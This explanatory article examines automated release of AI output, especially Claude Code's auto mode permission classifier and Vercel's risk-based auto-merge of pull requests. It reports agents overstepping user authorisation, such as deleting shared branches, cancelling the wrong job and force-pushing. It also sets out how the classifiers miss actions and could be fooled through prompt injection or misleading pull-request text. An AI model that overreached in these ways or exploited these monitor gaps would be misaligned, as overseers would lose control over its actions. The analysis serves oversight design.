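# Releasing AI outputs without case-by-case human review

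## What it means to release AI output without reviewing each case

Organisations increasingly let AI output take effect without a person checking each item. The output may be a change to a computer program, an action by an AI agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps, using other software), a mathematical proof, a diagnosis or an official decision. People instead decide beforehand what the system may do and what checks its output must pass, and afterwards they review the results across many cases. The difference is clearest in programming, because teams have long had a formal step in which one person approves another's work.

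### One code change, two routes

Suppose an invoicing website prints dates in the wrong order for Canadian customers. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the error. The agent finds the function responsible, rewrites six lines and opens a pull request. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and it becomes part of the program once a person or software merges it.

On the reviewed route, a colleague opens the pull request and reads the six lines. On GitHub, a website that hosts shared code, the colleague can comment, approve or request changes, as GitHub's *Pull request reviews* explains. A project can also block every merge until a set number of people with the right permissions have approved it, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. The colleague might notice that the new code fails on an empty date and ask for a correction. *AIDev* (2026),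 a paper on a dataset of agents' pull requests, describes a real exchange in which GitHub's Copilot agent took on an assigned issue, submitted a patch with a description, and revised the patch after a human reviewer's feedback. This is *case-level review*, in which a person examines an individual output and approves or rejects it before it takes effect.

On the automated route, no person reviews the pull request. The agent works under *permissions*, which are limits on what a system may read, change, send or approve. People set these limits in advance, and software enforces them. For example, the agent may edit the invoicing pages but not the code that takes payments. A program then assigns the change to a *risk tier*, a group of outputs that could do similar harm if wrong and that share a release rule. Changes to date formats are in a low tier, which requires only that the tests pass and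 that an AI reviewer raises no objection. The change meets both conditions and merges within minutes. This is *automated release*, in which an output takes effect without case-level review, though software may still check it.

After release, the change may be counted in *aggregate monitoring*, which means judging a system by its error, reversal and incident rates over many outputs. For code, one measure is the *revert rate*, the share of merged changes that developers later undo. Someone may also read the six lines in a *sampled audit*, in which people check a random or risk-weighted share of outputs, usually after release. If the team audits a random 2% of low-tier changes, it probably won't read this one, and will learn of the empty-date fault when a customer complains. The team can use an audit of that size to estimate how often such faults get through, but the audit will rarely stop a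 particular one.

A careful team first runs the automated reviewer in *shadow mode*, where its verdicts have no effect. People go on deciding as before, and the team compares their verdicts with the software's. The comparison reveals *false negatives*, harmful outputs that the software lets through, and *false positives*, harmless outputs that it blocks. Because human verdicts are the standard, a fault that both people and the software miss counts as agreement. The results also become unreliable with *drift*, a change over time in the inputs, model or surroundings. A new version of the coding agent may be enough to cause it.

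### Three positions for the person

The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI name three arrangements for human oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. As Datacraft's *Human oversight* paraphrases them, a person in the loop intervenes in every decision, a person on the loop intervenes during design and monitors the system in operation, and a person in command oversees the system as a whole and decides when and how to use it. *Human Agency and Oversight* describes the in-the-loop arrangement as a "capability" to intervene in every decision, so the label may apply even if the person never intervenes in practice.

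It is more useful to ask what happens when the person does nothing. If a person must approve each output, it isn't released until they do. If they can only intervene, the output is released anyway, so the safeguard depends on them noticing a problem in time and having a way to stop or undo it. A person who only sets the rules doesn't handle individual outputs, and can respond to a bad one only by changing what happens to later ones. In the invoicing example, the colleague who reads the six lines would be the approver, an engineer who watches the error rate and can roll back the change would be the one who intervenes, and the manager who decided that nobody needs to read date formats would be the one who sets the rules. One person can have all three roles for different kinds of output.

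There are also finer scales, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's ten-level scale of automation for undersea work by remote control. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, sets out five levels according to the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the approver level, the agent turns to the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or meets a condition the user has specified, so most of its actions go ahead without approval. An observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues say it is an open problem how to keep approvers from disengaging and giving "meaningless approvals".

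### Why case-level review gives way

The growing volume of AI output is one pressure to release it without reviewing each case. The December edition of Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) tracks pull requests on public GitHub that carry an agent's mark. Those marked by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 18,800 a week in December 2025 to 1.9 million a week in late November 2026. According to Amplifying's *Methodology*, such counts can swing by 30 to 40 percent between measurements, but a hundredfold rise is far outside that range. Meta's move to merge some changes automatically was also a response to growing code volume.

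It is not clear that the number of reviewers has kept pace with the amount of code agents write. *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers a study in which Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou at Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer reviewed the agent's code, fixed it and merged it. Small teams with more than 30 agent pull requests in those three months still mostly relied on one reviewer. The load was very uneven, though, and the median project had one or two agent pull requests in the same period.

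Outside programming, the evidence is more anecdotal. *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, by Tate and Yang, draws on a panel discussion with people from industry. An employee with a text generator can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and a subject expert then needs hours to correct it. By their account, the author of a draft used to do about 80 percent of the work and the reviewer the rest, but now the reviewer does about 80 percent. Some reviewers cope by letting material through.

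The other pressure would exist even with enough reviewers, because people who approve a long run of harmless items tend to stop looking closely. Psychologists study a broader version of this as automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid in place of one's own checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a classic experiment on it in 1999, and Skitka describes the experiment in full in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

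Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

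Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, or 41%, while students without an aid missed 0.18, or 3%. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, about 65%, although accurate instruments on the same screen showed the correct information. Nearly a quarter followed all six. On average, the aided students estimated the aid's reliability at around 81%, below the actual 94%, so blind faith does not explain these results well.

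Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, against 83.68 for students without it. They did worse on the few occasions when the aid was wrong, and organisations keep human reviewers to catch those errors.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka compared people working alone with pairs, and added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for half of them. Neither working in pairs nor the added word made a significant difference to either kind of error. Training affected how often students obeyed wrong instructions, but not how many events they missed when the aid was silent. Pilots have also followed false messages. Aviation Today (2000) described simulator trials in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, then said on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.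 A code reviewer is in a similar situation when every automated check on a pull request has passed, but has more time than the students and pilots did, so the percentages should not carry over directly.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same effect in real code review. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests (11,429 reviews in total) and compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews; many of the rest were comments without a verdict. Line-by-line comments fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviewers' experience. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so a general rise in leniency is an unlikely cause.

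Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, partly because reviewers commented less as they approved more. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the agents received updates during 2025, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The study did not measure code quality directly, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Anthropic has described a similar habit among users who answer Claude Code's permission prompts.

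An organisation can test whether its reviewers are still reading the outputs. The consultancy BCG suggests comparing their rejection rate with the error rate found in testing. If testing found errors in 20% of outputs and reviewers flag only 5%, the review is probably failing. BCG also suggests occasionally planting errors. A poor result does not by itself justify automated release, because an inattentive reviewer still catches some faults and any replacement must catch at least as many.

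### How common the practice is on public GitHub

Amplifying also samples merged agent pull requests and counts each as reviewed by a person only if GitHub shows a reviewer who is neither its author nor a bot. Its main figure covers "significant" repositories (stores of a project's code), meaning those owned by an organisation or starred by at least ten users. *Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 44.3% of 230 such pull requests from 7 May to 5 June 2026 had no human reviewer. The August edition of *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reports 54.5% of 268 from 16 July to 14 August. A later, partly overlapping sample gave 56%.

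The averages hide large differences between agents, which Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026) breaks down for the July–August sample.

| Agent | Human-reviewed, May–June 2026 | Human-reviewed, July–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 70.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 79.5% |
| Devin | 41.7% | 32% |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 32% |
| Jules | 37.5% | no figure |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 44.4% |
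| ZCode | no figure | 13.3% |

The samples are so small that, even if they were random, each headline figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The figures are also not shares of all agent-written code, because Amplifying drew up to 120 pull requests from each agent regardless of its output. In August, Claude Code marked about 514,000 pull requests a week and Devin fewer than 8,000. The ten-point rise is weak evidence of a trend, since the later sample added ZCode, which had a very low review rate, while Claude Code's review rate went up. The samples also exclude private repositories, where companies keep most of their commercial code.

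The definition of a reviewer matters at least as much as the sampling. If a developer has an agent write code, then reads every line and merges it under their own name, Amplifying's data counts no reviewer. Raida and Hou found this one-person arrangement in most agent pull requests.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used a looser definition and got a very different result. It drew on the histories of 2,860 public repositories and counted any human review, including the author's own. By that count, the share of merged agent pull requests with no review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the 14% for human-written ones. But averaged across projects over the whole period, only about a quarter of agent pull requests involved anyone besides the author, compared with just under half of human-written ones.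 Code that no second person had reviewed was therefore already common before agents wrote any of it.

The choice of projects can also reverse a comparison between agents and people. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review on 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests. In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests in their data, the share without a recorded review was 28.9% for agents and 34.5% for people. More than half of the reviewed agent pull requests had reviews only from other AI systems.

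Some projects seem to have arrived at rough risk tiers without writing them down. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects that merged work unreviewed did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests, compared with 41% of refactorings (changes that reorganise code without altering what it does) and 25% of bug fixes.

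## Claude Code's auto mode and the end of routine approval prompts

A coding agent takes many actions that don't appear in a pull request. To correct the date format on an invoicing website, it might change six lines of code, but also read forty files, run the tests, install a package and push a branch to a shared server. If a command deleted a database or a file read exposed a password, the six changed lines would look the same. Each action is therefore an output with its own release decision, separate from the decision to merge the code.

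Claude Code used to stop before most file edits and commands and ask the user to approve or refuse them. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a second AI model, the classifier, checks these actions instead. Anthropic released it as a research preview and advised customers to use it in isolated environments (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026).

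### Three tiers of action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, sorts actions into three tiers.

The first tier holds tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text, plus any commands the user has allowed in advance. These run immediately. Auto mode keeps a user's narrow rules, such as one allowing a code formatter, but suspends very broad ones. A rule that allows any Python script, for example, would let the agent do almost anything without the classifier checking it.

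The second tier is edits to files inside the project folder, except in a few protected locations, including the agent's own configuration. These edits also skip the classifier, because version control keeps the earlier text and people can review the change later.

Everything else goes to the classifier. This third tier includes shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, external tools, changes to files outside the project, and the launch of *subagents*, agents that take over part of the task. In the invoicing example, the agent would read its forty files and edit the six lines freely. The classifier would check the package installation, the push, and, unless the user already had a rule for it, the test run.

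Anthropic based the classifier's rules partly on its own incident log. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it prepared to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. In another, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. Both times the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for this kind of overreach and for honest mistakes. Blocking an action also works if the agent is following an attacker's instructions or a goal of its own.

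The rules have changed often since March. The classifier now blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved and from approving its own, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The March version also blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch, but the current one allows them by default. A team that wants a person to read code before it reaches that branch therefore has to protect the branch on the server or add its own rule.

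### What the classifier receives

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word answer, block or allow, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the same model considers it again, reasoning step by step before it answers. The second stage reviews only flagged actions, so it can only reduce the number of blocks. Writing out reasoning for only this small share of actions saves time and computation.

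The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the exact commands and requests the agent wants to execute. Anthropic deliberately removes the agent's explanations, the output of commands, and the contents of files and web pages.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier. Anthropic also removes the returned content because of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still block the agent's request because the user never asked it to send passwords anywhere. A separate program scans incoming content and warns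 the agent about suspicious passages.

A drawback of this design is that if the agent asks to delete job "abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. When Anthropic tried giving the classifier more context, it performed worse on overreaching actions. When Anthropic tried showing it only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Since March, Anthropic has added a little context, including the project's standing instructions to the agent and, before a command that would discard unsaved work, a check on whether any such work exists.

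Subagents need extra checks because their tasks come from the main agent, and a classifier that saw only the subagent would mistake its task for a user's request. The classifier therefore examines the task before the subagent starts and reviews the subagent's full list of actions when it finishes.

### The rules a user can set

Users can add two kinds of rule. Software applies the first kind before the classifier runs. An "allow" rule lets a matching command run, a "deny" rule blocks it in every mode, and an "ask" rule brings back the permission prompt for that command alone. These rules match the text of a command, not its effect, so Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that an "ask" rule for commands beginning with "git push" misses a push that the agent words differently.

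The second kind is written in ordinary sentences, which the classifier reads. By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the repositories already linked to it, but users can list other servers and storage to trust. They can also add "hard deny" rules, which nothing in the conversation can override, and "soft deny" rules, which an exception or a specific request can override. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, a command that overwrites the shared history of the code, but "clean up the repo" does not.

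A user may also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push until I've looked". The classifier treats that as a reason to block, but it keeps no separate record of the limit and rereads the conversation at every check. Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the message that set the limit. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for users who need a guarantee.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns that it was refused and usually looks for a safer method. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 over a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. These limits matter because each new attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. They offer less protection in unattended sessions. In March, Claude Code would end such a session when it reached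 a limit, but under the current rules the action doesn't run and the agent carries on.

### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before release. The first was 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The second was 52 real cases of overreach that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, which Anthropic generated for the test.

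| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless real actions blocked (false positives) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions let through (false negatives) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Generated data leaks let through (false negatives) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also made the classifier miss roughly two and a half times as many overreaching actions. Without the second stage, the classifier would have blocked about one in twelve harmless actions, making long unattended tasks hard to finish.

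The 17% figure corresponds to about nine misses out of 52. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30% (the 95% confidence interval). The sample also contains only overreach that somebody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which the user had not mentioned. Changing the classifier's instructions did not fix the problem without unacceptable trade-offs. Clearer authorisation may help. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code and two rival products, and found that they performed better when the scope of authorisation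 was explicit. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because edits inside the project bypass the classifier. Ordinary requests are probably clearer, so 81% is a poor estimate for everyday use, but the gap between the two figures suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on how precisely people state what they want.

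Anthropic said the classifier was a large improvement for people who had been running Claude Code with every check turned off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who read each prompt carefully. The case for making it the default therefore depended on how many users read prompts that carefully.

### How people answer permission prompts

Users accepted 93% of prompts according to the March post, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. These rates don't show that users were careless, because even a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of prompts if one in a thousand were dangerous.

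Users' settings show that auto mode replaced very little review for many people. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Most of these rules were extremely broad. 43% of users had allowed a programming language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly anything, and another 5% had allowed every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all checks off.

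Independent surveys also show that attention is patchy. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the real figures may be worse. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which are the requests that matter most.

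### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic planted dangerous commands in a test to find out whether people catch them. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they believed they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts as usual. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Once in each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then tested the auto mode classifier on the same commands.

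The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

Fatigue is a natural explanation for the decline, and it fits the change Yu and colleagues found among code reviewers. But Anthropic did not say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random, so the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

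Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other overlap figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or a person could stop a command, the two together would have blocked 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone, and 110 dangerous commands would still have gone through.

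The person added so little partly because people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. People blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six, and the combined catch rate would have been about 90.5%. The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way if they knew a classifier was checking too. Skitka's experiments with automated aids suggest that they might look less closely.

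The study measured only dangerous commands, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Judging whether auto mode is better overall also requires its false positive rate, and the only published figure is the 0.4% from March, for an earlier version with fewer rules. Anthropic also didn't report how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only a few dozen, the classifier's 89% is based on much less evidence than one would expect from the number 1,053.

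### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional. It used sessions flagged by its safety systems, from customers who had agreed to the use of their data. A model then scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database.

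In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something at severity level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. If users followed that advice, the manual sessions involved riskier tasks and would have produced more serious harm even with equally good checks. Differences in users' experience, or in how long they left the agent running, could bias the result in either direction.

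The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, about six manual ones and seven auto mode ones would then contain serious unrequested harm, so auto mode would have no advantage. With equal flagging rates, the advantage would remain. Anthropic has not published the flagging rates, so the comparison gives some support to auto mode but can't show how much harm it prevents.

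The same difficulty affects Anthropic's claim that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans "ship about 25% more" pull requests. People who adopt a new mode early may already have been more productive.

### Whether people would do better at another point

Anthropic ran or commissioned all the studies in favour of the new default, and because it sells Claude Code, it has a commercial interest in agents that work for hours without stopping. Outside firms attacked auto mode at Anthropic's request, and it withstood most or all of their attempts, depending on the test. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant prompts don't make people safe. He also pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode missed, and asked for more independent confirmation.

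The testers had less reason to be careful than ordinary users, because the code wasn't theirs and they would lose nothing if a command wiped the test environment. The size of this effect is unknown, but the catch rate for people working on their own projects could be well above 13.6%.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much higher rate. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. They saw only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. More than a third of those prompts were for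 overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous prompt in a long run of harmless ones. The two rates are not directly comparable, but Yan's result makes it hard to treat 13.6% as a general limit on human attention.

It is less clear that fewer prompts would help. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the person. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the first group. A third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "never", but in 114 of 140 cases they chose "ask", and when the assistant asked, they usually said yes. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach.

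People may pay more attention to some decisions than to others, judging by Anthropic's own figures. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan describes the whole task in readable form, while a prompt shows one command in the middle of it. Developers may also care more about the approach than about each step.

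The 39% figure shows that people are engaged when they review a plan, but not that they would catch a harmful instruction. Users often reject a plan because they want a different design, which has nothing to do with safety. Nobody has reported planting a dangerous step in a plan to see how many people notice, and the agent can still depart from an approved plan later.

People are also more attentive when they review code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, but 61% of this group often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely, only slightly fewer than the 67% among the other developers. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents,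 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. Heavy users may hear about more problems and also click through more prompts, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

So an organisation could reasonably drop routine prompts and still have people read the plan and the finished code. Auto mode lets the agent act without those prompts and leaves the merge as a separate decision, as it is for Anthropic's own code. But reading the finished code cannot undo a leaked password or a deleted database, so actions that could cause such harm have to be checked before the agent takes them.

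### Where Anthropic still recommends a person

When Anthropic announced that auto mode was now the default, it also advised users to keep reviewing the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Yet in one study, people missed 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if the person is asked rarely, knows the system and has time to think, but neither the tester study nor Yan's experiment covered that situation. A team that wants to follow the advice can add "ask" rules for its deployment commands and leave auto mode on for everything else. Whether a person is needed for less serious actions depends mostly on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could reverse it.

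Anthropic said on 22 October that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By mid-November it was also the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripted sessions and those set up for US health-privacy rules still started with manual approval.

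Anthropic notes that its published data apply only to Claude Code. The apps have a wider range of users and tasks, and part of the original reasoning may not apply to them. Edits inside a coding project can skip the classifier because version control makes them easy to reverse, but it can't undo a sent email or a completed purchase. Yan's participants probably resemble the people who use these apps more than Anthropic's testers did, and they stopped more than half of the overreach when the assistant asked about every action.

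## Vercel's experiment in merging low-risk code without a reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode removes routine prompts while an agent works, but the decision to merge the finished code is separate. The web hosting company Vercel has automated that decision for low-risk changes to its largest repository. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) describe how in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*.

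The repository holds Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow, dashboards and internal tools. It receives over 400 pull requests a week on average, and a person used to have to approve every one. Pull requests took an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready for review. Reviewers approved more than half without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

The figures suggest that much of the 29-hour wait produced very little, but they don't show that mandatory review was "theater", as Vercel concluded. A reviewer who reads a correct change carefully may have nothing to say about it, and authors may take more care when they expect a colleague to read their work.

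Vercel distinguishes two purposes of review, *alignment* (agreeing on what to build and how) and *verification* (confirming that the result works). On the invoicing website, deciding whether Canadian customers should see dates in their local format is alignment, and checking whether the new code prints them correctly is verification. Vercel argues that most changes to a mature program need only verification, and that AI can do this well.

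Vercel's system estimates how much damage a change could cause and approves the change if the likely damage is small. A low-risk change can still be wrong, such as one that gives a button the wrong colour, so the change's author and the project's ordinary tests have to establish that it works.

### How the classifier sorts changes

Google's Gemini, a language model, reads each pull request's title, description and changed lines, then classifies the change as high-risk or low-risk. High-risk changes affect authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure, and always need a human reviewer. Low-risk changes include styling, documentation, tests, refactorings and features that are still switched off. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a much larger system that also sorts changes by risk.

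The model has to quote lines from the change, then explain its reasoning, and then give the label. A language model writes its answer in order, and each part influences what follows, so if the label came first, the model might pick quotations to justify it. Quoting first also makes a misleading title, such as "fix typo", less likely to decide the outcome.

Regardless of the model's output, a pull request that changes 100 or more files is treated as high risk, and a person must review changes to files with designated owners. First-time contributors never get automatic approval, and if the model fails or returns an invalid answer, the change goes to a human reviewer.

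Vercel says it tuned the classifier to err on the side of false alarms, since a needless review does less harm than a dangerous change that nobody reads. But the classifier defaults to low risk when it finds no evidence of risk in the code. The two policies are compatible if the model tends to answer "high" whenever the code shows some sign of danger, but they conflict when the changed lines look harmless and the danger is elsewhere in the program.

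In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates gives an example of such a change from Customer.io, which sells messaging software. A developer adds code that sends a record of user activity to an outside service, which stores whatever it receives. The new code mentions only activity, but the record's definition, in another file, also includes names and email addresses. The code works and passes its tests, but it leaks personal data. Customer.io's reviewer follows the data through the program to catch this kind of fault. A classifier that looks for evidence in the changed lines could easily miss it.

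Vercel's accuracy figures don't suggest that the classifier is tuned very strongly toward false alarms either. It labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes high risk. The other 8% or so of security changes are labeled low risk and can merge without a reviewer unless a hard rule applies. The classifier labels only 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes high risk, but those are easy cases, and Vercel gives no figures for doubtful ones.

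An attacker could also try to manipulate the label, because whoever writes a pull request also writes the text the classifier reads. Vercel strips out invisible characters that could hide instructions, and gives the model no tools, so it can only choose between the two labels. The worst case is a high-risk change labeled low-risk, although Phamous and colleagues describe it as the automatic approval of one low-risk change. The hard rules and the exclusion of untrusted authors are the main protection against such mislabeling.

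### The rollout and its stopping thresholds

Vercel introduced the system in three phases, beginning with a shadow mode that compared the classifier's labels with the team's own assessment of risk. The team needed about three weeks of changes to the prompt to reach its accuracy targets. This phase could not test what would happen to code that nobody reviewed.

In the next phase, the classifier posted its label and reasoning on each pull request, and engineers could click a link to report a mistake. When a report was correct, the team added the case to its tests. In the final phase, a low-risk label counted as approval. Engineers could still ask a colleague for a review, but no longer had to wait for one.

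Before it started, Vercel set conditions for ending the experiment:

- a revert rate above 5.1%, three times the usual 1.7%
- more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, also about three times the usual number (a rollback returns the live site to an earlier version)
- negative sentiment among the engineers

Setting thresholds in advance is good practice, because a team that has invested in a new system will be tempted to explain away bad results. But the revert threshold was very loose. The 1.7% baseline covered all changes, including risky ones, whereas developers reverted only 0.39% of the low-risk changes that people reviewed during the experiment. Even if Vercel applied the threshold to unreviewed changes alone, developers could have reverted those changes at 13 times that rate without ending the experiment. When it reports the results, Vercel also mentions a 1% safety threshold, which is a much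 more useful test.

### Results

In the final phase, 671 low-risk changes merged without a reviewer, and developers reverted none of them. They reverted two of another 513 low-risk changes that had a voluntary review.

The average time to merge across the repository fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Low-risk changes took a median of half an hour to merge without a review and 2.3 hours with one. Each active author merged 3.8 pull requests a week, up from 2.6. Each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. Large high-risk changes waited 9 hours for a first review, down from 24.7.

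It is less clear that people reviewed the risky changes better. Reviewers rubber-stamped 11.9% of them, about the same as the earlier 12.4%. The share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Vercel attributes this to lighter workloads, but the classifier's warning comments could also explain much of the increase, since they pointed reviewers to possible problems.

The 671 unreviewed changes were 57% of the *low-risk* changes in the experiment, so they must have been less than 57% of all changes. The headline figure of 58% may come from a later period, when more engineers were skipping review.

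One change caused an incident during the experiment. It altered redirects in the site's middleware, the code that handles requests before they reach a page. The classifier labelled the change high risk, but a human reviewer approved it. The incident shows that reviewers can miss faults, though a single case can't show how often they do. It also suggests that sending reviewers fewer, riskier changes is not enough to prevent incidents, because they may still approve a faulty one.

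### What zero reverts in 671 changes prove

If each unreviewed change independently has the same probability *p* of being reverted, the probability of seeing no reverts in *n* changes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest revert rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no reverts. The answer is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*.

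For 671 changes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.45%. Vercel reports 0.6%, using the Wilson interval formula. With no failures, the interval's upper end is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84), or 0.57% here. Vercel's bound is higher mainly because it comes from a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three allows the full 5% at the upper end. Either way, the result is good evidence that the revert rate was below Vercel's 1% threshold.

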